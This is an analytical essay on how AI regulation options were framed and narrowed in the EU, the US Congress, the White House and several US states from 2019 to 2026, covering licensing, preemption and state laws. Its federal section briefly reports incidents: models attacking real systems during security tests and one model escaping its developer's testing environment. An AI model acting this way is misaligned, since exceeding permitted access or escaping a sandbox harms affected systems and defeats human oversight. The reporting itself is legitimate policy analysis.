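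### Framing or treaty powers

The EU can pass only the kinds of law that its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the single market. The EU has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights. Article 19 lets it combat discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability, but only if every member state agrees. A law under Article 114 needs only a qualified majority. Officials who cared mainly about discrimination therefore had a practical reason to describe it as an obstacle to trade, so the market language in the impact assessment is weak evidence of what they believed.

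In 2022 the Board asked why the Commission justified the liability directive by differences between national laws, when those laws differed just as much for other products and the Commission proposed to harmonise only the rules for AI. The legal basis seems to be at least part of the reason the Commission defined the problem that way.

Article 114 does not explain why the EU chose a product-safety law, however. The EU used the same article for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms through continuing duties and gives users ways to complain. The article was also the intended basis for the liability directive, and the basis for the systemic-risk tier and the nudifier ban, neither of which much resembles a typical product-safety rule. The treaties stayed the same from 2020 to 2026, so they can't explain why the options multiplied over that period. They better explain why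 some options never appeared. For instance, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and the Act exempts military AI altogether.

Habit and expertise probably mattered as much as law. The Commission has drafted product rules for decades, and its officials knew how to write another set. This is closer to Schiff's finding that agencies narrow broad aims to fit their own powers than to an effect of framing. Ronit Justo-Hanani's process-tracing study, *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022), compares three explanations for the EU's approach: global economic competition, the structure of its institutions, and the preferences of actors inside Europe. It concludes that all three mattered, at different stages. That seems right for the original proposal, but the study gives little help in ranking the three, and it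 appeared before the dispute over general-purpose models.

That fight is the best evidence that the frame had an independent effect. Between 2021 and 2023 the scope of regulation widened from uses of AI to include models, even though the treaties, the institutions and most of the negotiators stayed the same. The technology and the commercial stakes also changed, which weakens the comparison. But commercial pressure from Paris and Berlin favoured voluntary codes, and the EU adopted binding duties anyway.

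## How the choice of committee and level of government changes the options: the US federal government

The EU's options came from a single Commission file, which Parliament and the member states then amended, but the US federal government has no equivalent. Presidents issue orders, several congressional committees claim authority over AI, and the states pass their own laws while federal officials are still debating. A proposal can fail in one institution and reappear in another, sometimes years later and with different supporters.

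### Presidential orders, 2019 to 2025

Until 2026 most federal AI policy came from the White House, without new legislation.

| Date | Document | Main frame | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Donald Trump's order on American leadership in AI | Innovation | Research priorities, access to federal data, training, technical standards |
| October 2022 | Joe Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Bias | Five voluntary principles, including protection from discrimination and access to a human alternative |
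| October 2023 | Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Catastrophic-risk for the largest models, bias and innovation elsewhere | Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests, guidance to agencies |
| January 2025 | Trump's repeal of Biden's order | Innovation | Revocation, and a review of what agencies had done under the order |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | Innovation, as a race | Faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, fewer rules, some security testing |
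| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Innovation, as a race | Lawsuits against states, conditions on broadband grants, a request for federal legislation |

The 2019 order resembles most of the 63 documents Schiff studied, which focused on growth and security. The Blueprint covers hiring, lending and policing in some detail, but it was not binding. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to tell the government and share the results of safety tests.

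Biden could require this because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. No similar law allowed him to make the same companies test their models for discrimination, though civil rights law still applied to employers who used the models. Existing statutes therefore gave Biden a stronger instrument for addressing catastrophic risk than for addressing discrimination, whichever frame he found more convincing.

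Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The change of party explains that decision well enough without reference to how AI was framed.

### Six hearings on the oversight of AI

Congress could have written Biden's reporting duty into law, but in 2023 and 2024 it mostly held hearings. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony from the 21 witnesses by sorting short passages into themes.

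Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, so industry's share was smaller than that count implies. Eight witnesses worked for technology companies, including Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Leach classes the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry. The others were mostly academics, media executives and former AI company insiders. No witness represented a civil rights organisation, which fits Leach's complaint that the hearings neglected discrimination and other existing harms.

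Leach finds that company witnesses promoted three beliefs, which senators then adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told senators at the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

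The belief that AI development was inevitable made some options look pointless. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and the Democratic senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Other options drew objections based on American values. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for specific uses over "regulating the technology itself", so that Congress would not hinder innovation. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake detection company, warned against copying China.

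The pause is a fairly good example of an option that officials set aside because of how they understood AI. Outsiders had proposed it, and two signers of the letter asking for it, Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed it. His reason was a prediction about companies operating without rules, though the subcommittee had met to discuss rules. But he may also have dismissed the pause because few members would have voted for it.

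Leach's evidence is weaker on how senators came to hold these beliefs. The paper gives representative quotations without counting how often each belief came up, and senators could have arrived at the hearings already convinced. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit its developers' power. That claim is hard to reconcile with both men's support for licensing.

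### What happened to licensing

At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley turned the idea into an outline for a law. Under their framework, an independent body would license both sophisticated general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This was an unusual attempt to address the concerns of both the catastrophic-risk and bias frames with the same policy instrument. The framework would also make companies liable for the harm they caused.

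Congress did not take up the framework. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators had started their own process, a series of forums with experts and executives. Axios (2024) reported that senators disliked the closed doors and the ban on asking questions. One source complained of "a little bit of bogarting of territory". According to Jalonick (2024), the four senators' final report recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy a "consequential mistake". The secrecy also makes a non-decision harder to detect, because outsiders have little record of how licensing fared in those discussions.

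Licensing also started in Blumenthal's subcommittee, which would probably have needed the Senate Commerce Committee's cooperation to create a new regulator. The Commerce Committee oversees science and technology policy and many of the relevant agencies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). In 2024, under Cantwell, it advanced bills to give the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Republicans then won the Senate, and Cruz replaced her as chair.

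In May 2025 Cruz held a hearing on winning the AI race. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he called standards a "code word for regulation". Altman testified again, this time suggesting that industry could be trusted to work out the right standards itself. Democrats on the committee still raised other options, including labels for AI-generated content and independent audits. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a similar pattern at another Commerce hearing, where most witnesses came from industry. The day before that hearing, an advocacy group had asked the committee for formal safety standards.

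Altman may not have been giving each committee the answer it wanted, since the hearings were two years apart and both the president and OpenAI's commercial position had changed. The contrast between Cantwell's committee and Cruz's is clearer evidence because the jurisdiction was the same. It suggests that the chair, who has the most influence over witnesses and bills, matters more than the committee.

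Hawley and Blumenthal kept working on the idea, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A year later, when other senators began discussing a power to block releases, this bill already contained a similar proposal.

### Preemption as a dispute over who decides

Federal preemption leaves the choice among options to Congress instead of the states. If Congress is deadlocked, a ban on state AI laws removes most of the options that any American legislature is likely to enact.

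Supporters of the 2025 moratorium put it into a budget bill, which could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Budget rules exclude provisions with no effect on federal finances, so the Senate's version made the halt on state AI laws a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced most state AI laws with "essentially nothing". After the Senate rejected it 99–1, Trump used a December order to pursue much the same aim through the courts and broadband grants.

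In March 2026 the White House published a framework that argued more explicitly about which level of government should regulate AI. Biometric Update reports that it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, and said states should therefore not regulate it. States could keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. A Lawfare article makes a similar argument, using a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI as an example of a rule that affects only the local community and doesn't change how companies build their models.

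In the United States, the way AI is framed helps determine which level of government handles it. The federal government looks like the natural regulator if the problem is how companies build AI, while a state can deal with an employer unfairly rejecting someone. This argument has some merit, but it was also convenient for companies that wanted fewer state rules and faced no federal ones.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had motivated her. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large developers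 would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Roll Call reports that the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day.

It was unclear which state laws the draft would displace. A list from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) includes a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thought the draft could also displace the three existing state laws on frontier developers, and Bullock expected courts to read it even more broadly. The draft took its federal duties largely from options the states had developed, and it would have stopped the states from improving them. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the federal duties with the laws in California,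 New York and Illinois, and Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions were copied almost word for word.

Safety groups attacked the preemption clause, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to FAI, a think tank, the bill's federal rules would override new state laws only on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had also campaigned against the draft, still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

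By early December, Trahan had revised the bill, and there were also two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Effect on state law | Federal power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most AI laws halted for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Laws on development preempted for three years | Daily fines |
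| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar, depending on the developer's size | Preemption limited to audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Commerce Secretary can suspend development or deployment in an emergency |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | Some laws overridden | Government can block a release, and the company can go to court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by independent bodies, no binding safety standards | Stronger laws stand | Government can block dangerous models |
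| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Evaluations by independent bodies | Stronger laws stand | Companies need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government standards and testers, liability for unintended actions | Stronger laws stand | Government can block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The changes between June and July could have come from a new understanding of the risk, critics' pressure or both. The later loss of preemption is easier to explain. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan had less need for House votes from Obernolte's party. Obernolte, who wanted preemption, is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill. The "catastrophic risks" frame can't be the reason, because Trahan also used it in July, when the bill still preempted state laws.

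### How a power to block releases reached the Senate

The federal government kept a model from the public before any of these bills proposed a way to do so. Mythos had alarmed the Trump administration in April. For months before that, the administration had dismissed such risks and concentrated on stopping state laws. In early June, Trump ordered the National Security Agency to lead voluntary tests of frontier models' hacking abilities. Officials also discussed requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

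On 12 June the administration went much further, using export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that in practice this required the company to withdraw all public access. He calls the result a "de facto licensing regime", improvised from powers that Congress had not designed for AI and imposed without due process for the company.

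The incidents continued over the summer. In four cases that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its models attacked real computer systems during security tests because the supposed simulation was connected to the internet. On 23 July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act announced the bill, which includes the emergency power. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican Erin Houchin refers to a model that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Lieu's shutdown bill, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, appeared the same day.

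Senate Democrats meanwhile asked the administration what its policy was. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that five of them thought the existing approach to access was creating uncertainty for companies and for national security. By 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) was reporting that a bipartisan safety bill might appear within days.

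Under the terms being discussed, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, which addressed one of the main complaints about the June decision. Senators seem to have been writing rules for a power that the executive branch had already used, although none of the negotiators has publicly explained it that way. The earlier Hawley–Blumenthal bill had also made the idea more familiar. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was available, and the administration then showed that it was willing to use something similar.

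The choice of committee can't explain this change. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee in 2025, when he called standards a code word for regulation, and he still chaired it when he negotiated a power to block models. His party and the president hadn't changed either. His statements on the talks focused on biological and nuclear threats, a much narrower problem than AI in general. This narrower focus may have helped him reconcile the power with his dislike of regulation.

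The institution did affect the details. Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The Commerce Committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. In a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of outside groups went further, arguing that AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asking for binding standards that the states could exceed. When Everett and Gold reported the standstill two weeks later, Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

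### Trump's words and his administration's actions

Trump's statements in the autumn give little idea of what his administration was doing. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on the subject, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

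His officials had already kept a model from the public when he made that last remark. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that a formal licensing system would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

A researcher who coded only the president's speeches would put the White House firmly in the innovation frame and miss that it also restricts models it considers dangerous. The speeches and the restrictions are compatible if officials see a powerful model mainly as a weapon that rivals might obtain. In that case the race with China is a reason to control access, and export controls are the obvious instrument. That view would also explain why the administration could act so drastically against one company and still oppose general rules for the industry.

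### The dispute over a new Senate committee

With the talks stalled, some Democrats decided that the Senate's existing committees were part of the problem. In September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both parties' leaders for a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the permanent committees. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) connects the request to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar call from Senator Luján of New Mexico.

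After the midterms, the idea became an issue in the contest to lead the new Democratic majority. Schumer wanted to return as majority leader, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland ran against him. On 19 November Hickenlooper wrote to both, asking them to consider a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep pace with AI, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people controlling the process (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

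Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that the committee would develop legislation while existing committees kept their oversight of the industry. Van Hollen also wanted mandatory independent evaluations and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda. The contest was still undecided at the end of November.

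Under Schumer's approach, each committee would handle the part of AI within its authority, such as labour, intelligence or commerce. A single committee would have to define the overall problem. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* defines it as the danger of automated AI research. Hickenlooper's letter is broader, covering jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, war and loss of control, but does not mention discrimination. If a committee's first witnesses reflect its founders' concerns, the bias frame will start at a disadvantage.

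Unlike the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Van Hollen's committee would share its authority, so it would be a much weaker basis for a policy monopoly. It might also achieve less, because a committee that can hold hearings but can't send bills to the floor would increase attention to AI without giving its members much control over the law.

### What changed suddenly in 2026

Attention to AI rose sharply. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The amount of proposed legislation is weaker evidence of this rise. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, but Ha's total of 204 for 2021 to 2024 was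 already about 50 a year.

Counts of AI hearings will also depend on whether researchers include investigations of Nvidia. The company has admitted that smugglers took its chips to China, and lawmakers questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at several hearings in early December. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists more investigations of Nvidia that Democrats plan for 2027. A researcher who classified all of these as AI would find an even larger surge, much of it about smuggling and corruption.

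The content of the proposals changed more clearly than their number.

| Option | Furthest stage by July 2025 | Stage by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on state laws with no federal replacement | Voted on and rejected | Absent from the three main frontier bills |
| Licences for the most capable models | Outlined by two senators | Drafted as a bill |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | Discussed as part of licensing | Drafted in several bills |
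| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Raised by outsiders, as a pause | Drafted for discussion |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Raised by outsiders | Drafted as a bill |

The fourth row shows the biggest reversal. In 2023, a sympathetic subcommittee chair treated slowing AI development as impossible. But the draft SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Celeste Maloy, would let the Commerce Department's AI centre set limits on the growth of a model's capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

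Congress had enacted none of these options by early December. Federal policy changed through the June testing order, the export controls and the auditing deadline, but Trump could reverse all three as quickly as he repealed Biden's order. Attention and the options Congress drafted therefore seem to have shifted suddenly in 2026 while federal law barely changed, which is consistent with punctuated equilibrium theory.

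The order of events fits the theory less well, because under the theory a new image and venue should come before the change in policy. In 2026, intelligence and export-control officials acted within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, months before the search for a new committee. Direct evidence of a model's abilities, rather than critics' efforts to change its image, seems to have first prompted the officials to act.

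### Party control and China policy

Party control explains much of the federal record, including the repeal of Biden's order, the change in the Commerce Committee and probably the loss of preemption from Trahan's bill. It cannot explain why senators began drafting a power to block models in September, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers. Some Republicans may have been preparing for the midterms, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found disagreement within both parties at the time, and the Senate talks were bipartisan.

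The Democratic majorities that take over on 3 January 2027 will offer a better test. If they pass a licensing bill that the previous Congress would have rejected, party control will be the simplest explanation, especially for provisions that Republicans opposed in 2026. But the events of the summer could still have motivated the bill. On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) still cited unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models as the background to Democrats' plans.

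Competition with China is a weaker explanation for the direction of change because politicians have used it to support very different policies. In 2025 they cited it as a reason to halt state laws. In 2026 Houchin presented guardrails as a way to stay ahead of adversaries. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hickenlooper wanted to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. When Schumer requested a classified briefing in September, *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) listed technology transfers to China alongside model testing and cyberattacks.

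China policy influenced which instrument the administration used first. Officials had been restricting chip exports for years, and they could use the same legal powers when they became worried about Fable 5. Export controls would have been useless if the government's main fear had been discrimination.

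## Same institutions, different problem definitions: US state laws

Every US state can regulate businesses that operate there, but none can use export controls against an AI company. Most states also have similar institutions, including a governor who can veto bills and an attorney general who can sue companies that break state rules. In 2024 and 2025, four states used these powers to address three different problems. Colorado legislated against discriminatory decisions, Texas against the use of AI with intent to harm, and California and New York against catastrophes involving the largest models.

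### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

The Colorado bill came out of a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum organised, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, so that both states would have the same bill.

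Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill (SB) 24-205 in April 2024. The first version (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It also had rules for general-purpose models, much like those the EU had just agreed. Developers would have had to adopt a copyright policy, summarise their training data and explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies building on it. Another provision required them to mark AI-generated content so that software could detect it.

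None of these extra duties appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary of the law as enacted a month later. Rodriguez told the Senate that the bill had started with "a much broader scope" but that its core was "high-risk discrimination". Legislators rarely say so plainly that their definition of a problem decided which options they kept. But Rodriguez also needed votes, and The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the governor's administration wanted him to replace the bill with a task force.

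The remaining duties were demanding. An employer using AI to rank job applicants would have to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects, tell applicants about it and offer human review on appeal where technically feasible. The law defined discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so an employer could break it without meaning to. An employer that followed the required steps would start any court case with a presumption in its favour.

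The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses at a House committee hearing, only one of whom supported the bill. Trade unionists and Denver's chamber of commerce opposed it, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted changes. The attorney general's office thought the safeguards were too weak, while Governor Jared Polis thought they were too burdensome. The House passed the bill 41 to 22, mostly along party lines.

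Connecticut and Colorado considered twin bills that defined the problem in the same way, and both states had Democratic governors. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, killed his state's bill by threatening to veto it. Colorado's legislators passed theirs a day later, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The outcomes differed largely because of how strongly each governor objected.

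Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* notes that he asked legislators to "reexamine" the concept of algorithmic discrimination. He objected to regulating results regardless of intent, which he thought was unusual for a discrimination law. However, federal employment law has long covered some unintentional discrimination.

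Business groups made two different arguments. AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) predicted harm to AI start-ups and to the state's growth. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, said that a law about AI ignored discrimination by people, and that Colorado should strengthen its consumer and civil rights laws. This second argument also treats the problem as bias, but proposes a different policy option. It is hard to dismiss, because an applicant rejected because of bias is no better off if a human manager made the decision.

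### From preventing bias to explaining decisions

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the law. Negotiators repeatedly failed to agree on whether the developer or the company using the system should be liable. In August 2025 a special session of the legislature only postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026. It argued that the law contradicted itself by forbidding differential treatment but exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department supported the suit (Stateline, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

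Four days later Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 to replace the 2024 law, which never took effect. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed both chambers within nine days and became law on 14 May.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Employers must instead tell applicants when an automated system will materially influence a decision, and explain the system's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. Rejected applicants can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's older laws still forbid discrimination, and courts will divide fault between developer and employer, but the new act does not require anyone to check for bias in advance. The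 legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act and assumed it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The weaker duties attracted much wider support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at a Senate hearing, with 12 in favour and none opposed. The ACLU and the Colorado Technology Association testified on the same side, and seven Republican senators sponsored the bill.

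The lawsuit probably did more to speed up the new act than to shape its content. Polis had objected to the central concept in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and the legislature's staff trace the act to several task forces (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The court order gave both sides a reason to settle quickly on something close to what the governor had wanted for two years.

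The attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's suit. But as of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the date by which companies must comply.

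### Texas and the question of intent

A Texas bill of December 2024 was much like Colorado's first law, with a duty of care and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Business groups and conservatives objected. In March 2025 the bill's sponsor, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, introduced a much narrower one, HB 149, which became law in June and took effect in January 2026.

The Texas law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and unequal effects alone are not enough to prove that intent. It also bans AI intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime. The attorney general enforces the law and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

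Requiring intent removes most of the reason for testing. An employer can measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but a statistical test can't show what its designers intended. If the problem is malicious people, a prohibition is a sensible remedy and a yearly impact assessment seems unnecessary.

In Texas, the definition of the problem and the policy options changed together, while the sponsor, the legislature and the majority party stayed the same. This seems to be good evidence that the definition shaped the options, but the influence may have gone the other way. Businesses disliked the assessments, and Capriglione may have adopted the narrower definition because it made them unnecessary.

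### The options that California and New York dropped

California's SB 1047 began with a different problem, the risk that the most capable models would cause mass casualties or other severe harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of how anyone used them. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

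Wiener had already weakened the bill that August, partly in response to Anthropic. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should focus on companies whose failures led to harm rather than prescribe methods. The amendments removed a proposed state regulator, criminal penalties for false statements, and most fines for conduct that had not yet caused harm.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that rules based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument for regulating uses instead of models. Newsom therefore accepted much of the catastrophic-risk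 frame but rejected the bill's remedy. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and several of them had lobbied against the bill.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessments. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted the first three, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. An earlier version also required independent audits, but legislators removed them even though the governor's experts had supported outside assessment.

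New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the state's public records law will not apply to companies' incident reports.

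| Option dropped | Where it had appeared | Argument against it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | SB 1047 | Developers cannot foresee or control what others do with a model | SB 53 and RAISE instead fine companies for breaking publication and reporting rules |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 | People would hesitate to build on open models that a developer might switch off | New York's governor raised the idea in 2026 |
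| Independent audits | SB 1047 and an early SB 53 | Auditors had no agreed standards to apply | Illinois enacted them |
| A specialised state regulator | Early SB 1047 | It would have too much power over a field that changes quickly | New York created an office |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | The standard was too vague, and New York's rules should match California's | Absent from the California and New York laws |

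All five options came from the catastrophic-risk frame, and their opponents mostly objected to cost, vagueness or practicality. Framing helps to explain why legislators drafted the options but not why they removed them. Kingdon's tests of technical feasibility and acceptability, and the opposition of a wealthy local industry, are more useful for explaining the removals.

Several of the options returned within two years. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027. The law requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). In September 2026, Governor Hochul said that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The frame had not changed in either state, but the summer's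 break-ins had made the danger more believable.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, defends the laws as they stand. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a fair argument against telling companies which safety methods to use, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor could check whether a company follows the methods it has published.

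### What each kind of law leaves out

| Law | Whom it regulates | What triggers a duty | Main instrument | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | AI is a substantial factor in a decision about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
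| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of automated decision systems | A system materially influences such a decision | Notice, explanation, human review | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | People and companies that develop or deploy AI in Texas | Intent to discriminate or cause certain other harms | Prohibitions | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or a serious incident | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
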